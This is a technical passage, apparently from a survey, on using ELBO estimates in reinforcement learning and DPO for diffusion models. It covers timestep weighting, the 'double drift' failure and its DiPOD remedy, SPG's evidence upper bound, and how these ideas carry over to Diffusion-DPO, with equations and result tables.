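Choi and colleagues also compared three timestep weights. For flow matching, with noise level $t$ between 0 and 1, these multiply the squared velocity error by:

- $(1-t)/t$, which they call path-KL and which gives the standard ELBO;
- 1, the simple weight;
- $t\,d$ divided by the summed absolute error, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. This adaptive weight keeps a draw with a large error from having a large gradient.

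They tried each weight with a single random timestep and with an average over all timesteps. Training was stable and successful in all six cases except the two versions of path-KL.

The "ELBO-based" estimate that worked well was therefore not the standard ELBO, but the simple weight still has a likelihood interpretation because it meets Kingma and Gao's condition for being an average ELBO of noisy images. Path-KL concentrates on fine detail. With ten evenly spaced timesteps, it puts 47% of its weight on the least noisy one, compared with 10% for the simple weight. Its average weight is also about twice as large, and the runs used the same penalty settings, so separate tuning might have made path-KL stable.

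For flow matching models, this supports the constant weight on velocity errors that some versions of Diffusion-DPO already use. It provides little evidence about Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL, where the constant weight usually applies to noise errors. That is equivalent to weighting velocity errors by $(1-t)^2$, which the comparison didn't include.

The comparison between one timestep and all of them is relevant to the Jensen step because both versions exponentiate an estimated log-ratio, and averaging over timesteps before exponentiating made little difference. But these log-ratios were probably small, because the model generated new images after every few updates. Diffusion-DPO's margins can grow much larger, which makes the Jensen step matter more.

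Other work suggests that noisy estimates can still disrupt training. *V-GRPO* (2026), which also uses weighted ELBOs in GRPO, analyses a training failure and addresses it with three ways to reduce the estimate's variance.

### Double drift

*GDSD* (2026) reports that in diffusion language models, the bias from ELBOs can make training collapse. Jiang and colleagues attribute such failures to what they call double drift. First, the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood grows. Because the ELBO's gradient includes the gradient of this gap, the training direction then drifts from the true policy gradient.

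The two gradients agree when the gap is zero, and Jiang and colleagues also bound the error when it isn't. Suppose that no advantage exceeds $A_{\max}$ in size, that the gap's slope changes at a rate of at most $L$ as the parameters change, and that the average gap on the model's own samples is $\bar G$. Then

$$\big\|\text{ELBO-based gradient} - \text{true gradient}\big\| \leq A_{\max}\sqrt{2L\bar G}$$

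This is because a smooth function that can't go below zero can't be steep where it is close to zero. The square root makes this condition demanding, since halving the bound requires a gap four times smaller.

A language model with two tokens, each either A or B, makes the drift visible. The model fills in the tokens in random order. Let $b$ and $d$ be the probabilities of A for the first and second token when both are hidden, and $a$ and $c$ the same probabilities when the other token already shows A. Then

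$$p(\mathrm{AA}) = \tfrac12\,bc + \tfrac12\,ad, \qquad \mathrm{ELBO}(\mathrm{AA}) = \tfrac12\log(bc) + \tfrac12\log(ad)$$

If both routes have probability 0.25, the gap is zero. If training changes them to 0.49 and 0.01, AA is as likely as before, but its ELBO has fallen by 1.27.

Jiang and colleagues started such a model with no gap and trained it on exact gradients of the ELBO objective. The gap grew substantially. Exact gradients have no sampling noise, so noise can't explain the growth.

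### Keeping the gap small

Their remedy, DiPOD, trains the model on its own samples. Let $p_{\mathrm{old}}$ be the model's current distribution and $G_\theta$, as before, the ELBO gap. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim p_{\mathrm{old}}}\big[\log p_{\mathrm{old}}(x_0) - \mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x_0)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{old}}\,\|\,p_\theta) + \mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathrm{old}}}\big[G_\theta(x_0)\big]$$

Maximizing the ELBO on these samples lowers the right-hand side, which reaches zero when the model generates the same distribution as before and has no gap. Jiang and colleagues prove that alternating this step with policy updates improves the reward until the true gradient is small. The proof assumes that the network can represent every distribution reached during training with zero gap. For images, a finite number of Gaussian steps can only approximate this.

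In practice they add $\gamma\,\nabla_\theta\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x_0)$ to the update for every sample, usually with $\gamma = 0.05$. If the method already uses ELBOs throughout, this is the same as adding $\gamma$ to every advantage. With exact likelihoods, this constant would have no effect on average, because the average of $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$ over the model's own samples is zero. With ELBOs, it pushes the model, on average, towards a smaller gap between the ELBO and the exact log-likelihood.

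They tested this on LLaDA 8B Instruct, the model from which LLaDA 1.5 was trained. MATH500 contains competition problems, and Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number. The sandwiched policy gradient in the table replaces some ELBOs with upper bounds, as explained below. All scores are percentages for answers of up to 256 tokens:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
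|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 77.2 | 32.4 | 16.8 | 6.7 |
| ELBOs throughout | 81.5 | 36.6 | 12.5 | 6.9 |
| ELBOs throughout, with added term | 83.2 | 37.0 | 75.4 | 25.8 |
| Sandwiched policy gradient | 84.2 | 37.8 | 52.0 | 25.1 |
| Sandwiched policy gradient, with added term | 84.9 | 40.0 | 80.1 | 97.6 |

The large gains on Countdown and Sudoku are less certain than they appear in the table. Results varied widely between random seeds, and Sudoku runs tended to end near 25%, 40% or 100%. At lengths of 128 and 512 tokens, the added term lowered the sandwiched method's scores on both puzzles. On Countdown, $\gamma = 0.05$ gave 80%, but 0.03 gave 55% and 0.07 gave 53%.

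Jiang and colleagues' baselines are also weak. They report 52.0% on Countdown at this length for the sandwiched policy gradient, but *SPG*, the paper that introduced the method, reports 70.7%. Their version with ELBOs throughout got 12.5%, while the one in *SPG* got 66.0%. These two versions differ in their loss and in how they mask the text, so using ELBOs doesn't by itself explain the collapse.

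Results on robot control were more consistent. The policy started from random weights, so nothing guaranteed a small gap. Jiang and colleagues first trained it on its own actions for about a minute and a half, then ran ordinary reinforcement learning for around four hours. Rewards rose faster on all six movement-tracking tasks.

### An upper bound for samples to be made less likely

*SPG* attacks the same problem from the other side. It keeps the ELBO for answers with positive advantages and uses an evidence upper bound for the rest, since pushing down an upper bound does force the likelihood down eventually. For any exponent $k \geq 1$,

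$$\log p_\theta(x_0) \leq \frac1k\log\mathbb{E}_{q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\left[\left(\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T})}{q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\right)^{k}\right]$$

At $k=1$ this is the exact log-likelihood, which is hard to compute because the logarithm is outside an average over whole trajectories. For masked text, the paper derives a looser bound that treats each token separately.

Its toy example uses the same two-token model. For the first token of AA, the two estimates are

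$$\text{lower: } \tfrac12(\log a + \log b), \qquad \text{upper: } \tfrac1k\log\frac{a^k+b^k}{2}$$

Suppose $a = 0.9$, $b = 0.1$ and the answer AA is bad. The slope of the lower estimate is 0.56 with respect to $a$ and 5 with respect to $b$, so training mostly reduces $b$, which is already small. This can drive the estimate to minus infinity while $a$ barely changes. For the upper estimate with $k = 2$, the slopes are 1.10 and 0.12, so training mostly reduces $a$.

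Jiang and colleagues object that a bound on the objective doesn't make the gradient correct at each step. In their two-token experiment, the gap grew less with the sandwiched method than with ELBOs alone, but it still grew substantially. They also point out that the tokenwise bound depends on the structure of masking and doesn't hold for diffusion models in general.

Training also ignores a constant in the tokenwise bound, because the constant doesn't affect the gradient. Without it, the estimate may not be an upper bound. For example, if $a = d = 0.9$ and $b = c = 0.1$, AA has a probability of 0.41, but the estimate with $k = 1.5$ is 0.34.

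The paper's ablation is nonetheless informative, because it changes only the treatment of answers with negative advantages. Scores are averages over three answer lengths, and the Sudoku prompts include three solved examples:

| Treatment of below-average answers | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 77.4 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 68.8 |
| Lower the ELBO | 80.9 | 37.4 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
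| Lower the upper bound | 81.6 | 36.7 | 69.3 | 86.1 |
| Lower a mixture of both | 83.1 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |

Lowering the ELBO isn't guaranteed to lower the likelihood, but it accounts for between 61% (GSM8K) and 89% (Countdown) of the improvement on each task. The upper bound adds less, and its gain is sometimes fragile. On Sudoku, changing $k$ from 1 to 1.5 cut the score for the upper bound alone from 86.1 to 37.7. The researchers also chose checkpoints and exponents by test accuracy, so differences of a point or two mean little.

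How the noisy versions were made mattered more on Countdown. LLaDA generates its answers in blocks from left to right, whereas the forward process masks tokens anywhere. Masking one block at a time made the partly masked texts more like those the model receives during generation. This raised the upper-bound method's score on Countdown from 45.4 to 69.3 but made no difference to that method on MATH500. The change is the text counterpart of correcting the posterior substitution. Image generators usually follow paths closer to their forward process, so they would probably gain less from such a correction.

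Using recorded trajectories avoids the mismatch, but it was slow here too. In the paper's comparison, a trajectory-based method took 7.5 minutes per update instead of 0.6 and averaged 46.1 on Countdown.

### Why the two lines of evidence differ

Choi and colleagues' success is compatible with Jiang and colleagues' failures, because an ELBO can give a better training signal than a noisy trajectory and still become less accurate as training continues. Nobody tracked the gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood in the image experiments, so a loss of accuracy would have been noticed only if it lowered the reward.

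The image experiments also had safeguards against drift. The proximal gradient loss multiplies an image's gradient by $A - \log\rho$, where $A$ is the image's advantage and $\rho$ is the estimated likelihood ratio between the current model and the one that generated the image. The loss therefore stops lowering a bad image's likelihood once $\log\rho$ falls to $A$. In these runs, rewards were between 0 and 1, and advantages were at most 0.1 in magnitude. A separate penalty on changes in the network's predictions discouraged it from altering its denoising paths. The plain loss lacks the first safeguard, and its combination with the ELBO and the noisy sampler was the only configuration that needed gradient clipping.

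Sampling new images during training provides another check on the ELBO as an estimate of likelihood. If training lowers a bad image's ELBO but not its likelihood, the model still generates similar images in the next batch, and the average reward stops improving.

### From generated images to preference pairs

*Diffusion Policy Optimization without Drifting Apart*, an earlier version of the DiPOD paper, notes that preference training with DPO faces a closely related problem, but doesn't test this. The argument behind double drift applies to both reinforcement learning and DPO. The finding that lowering an ELBO can be useful in practice also applies to both, so the part of the Diffusion-DPO loss that lowers the ELBO of rejected images is unlikely to be purely harmful.

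The remedies transfer less well to Diffusion-DPO. DiPOD's added term leaves the output distribution unchanged only because it uses the model's own samples. Adding the ELBOs of a fixed set of winners and losers would also shift the model towards those images. A closer equivalent would be to generate some images during training and add their ordinary denoising errors to the loss. Generating each image would take tens of network evaluations, compared with four for a Diffusion-DPO update on a pair. The sandwiched method's upper bound has no practical counterpart for images yet.

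Training on pairs also makes the likelihood estimate more important. In the plain policy gradient, the reward determines how strongly each new image affects the update, and the ELBO supplies only the direction. In Diffusion-DPO, the estimate also determines the strength, so an error can make training ignore a pair or keep making large updates on it. Diffusion-DPO collects no new images or rewards that could correct the error.

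The largest difference is how far the model moves from the reference. Reinforcement learning compares the current model with a recent copy, whereas Diffusion-DPO compares it with the original model throughout training. If beta is 0.03, as estimated earlier, a margin of 3 requires the winner's ELBO to rise by about 100 relative to the loser's. Choi and colleagues' targets of at most 0.1 use differently weighted errors, so they aren't directly comparable with that figure, but their updates are clearly meant to be much smaller. In the one-step Gaussian example, the surrogate margin was accurate near the reference but poor far from it.

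Kang and colleagues copy the trained model into the reference from time to time, so fewer training updates separate the two models in each comparison. This doesn't undo double drift, because a gap that both models share still affects the gradient.
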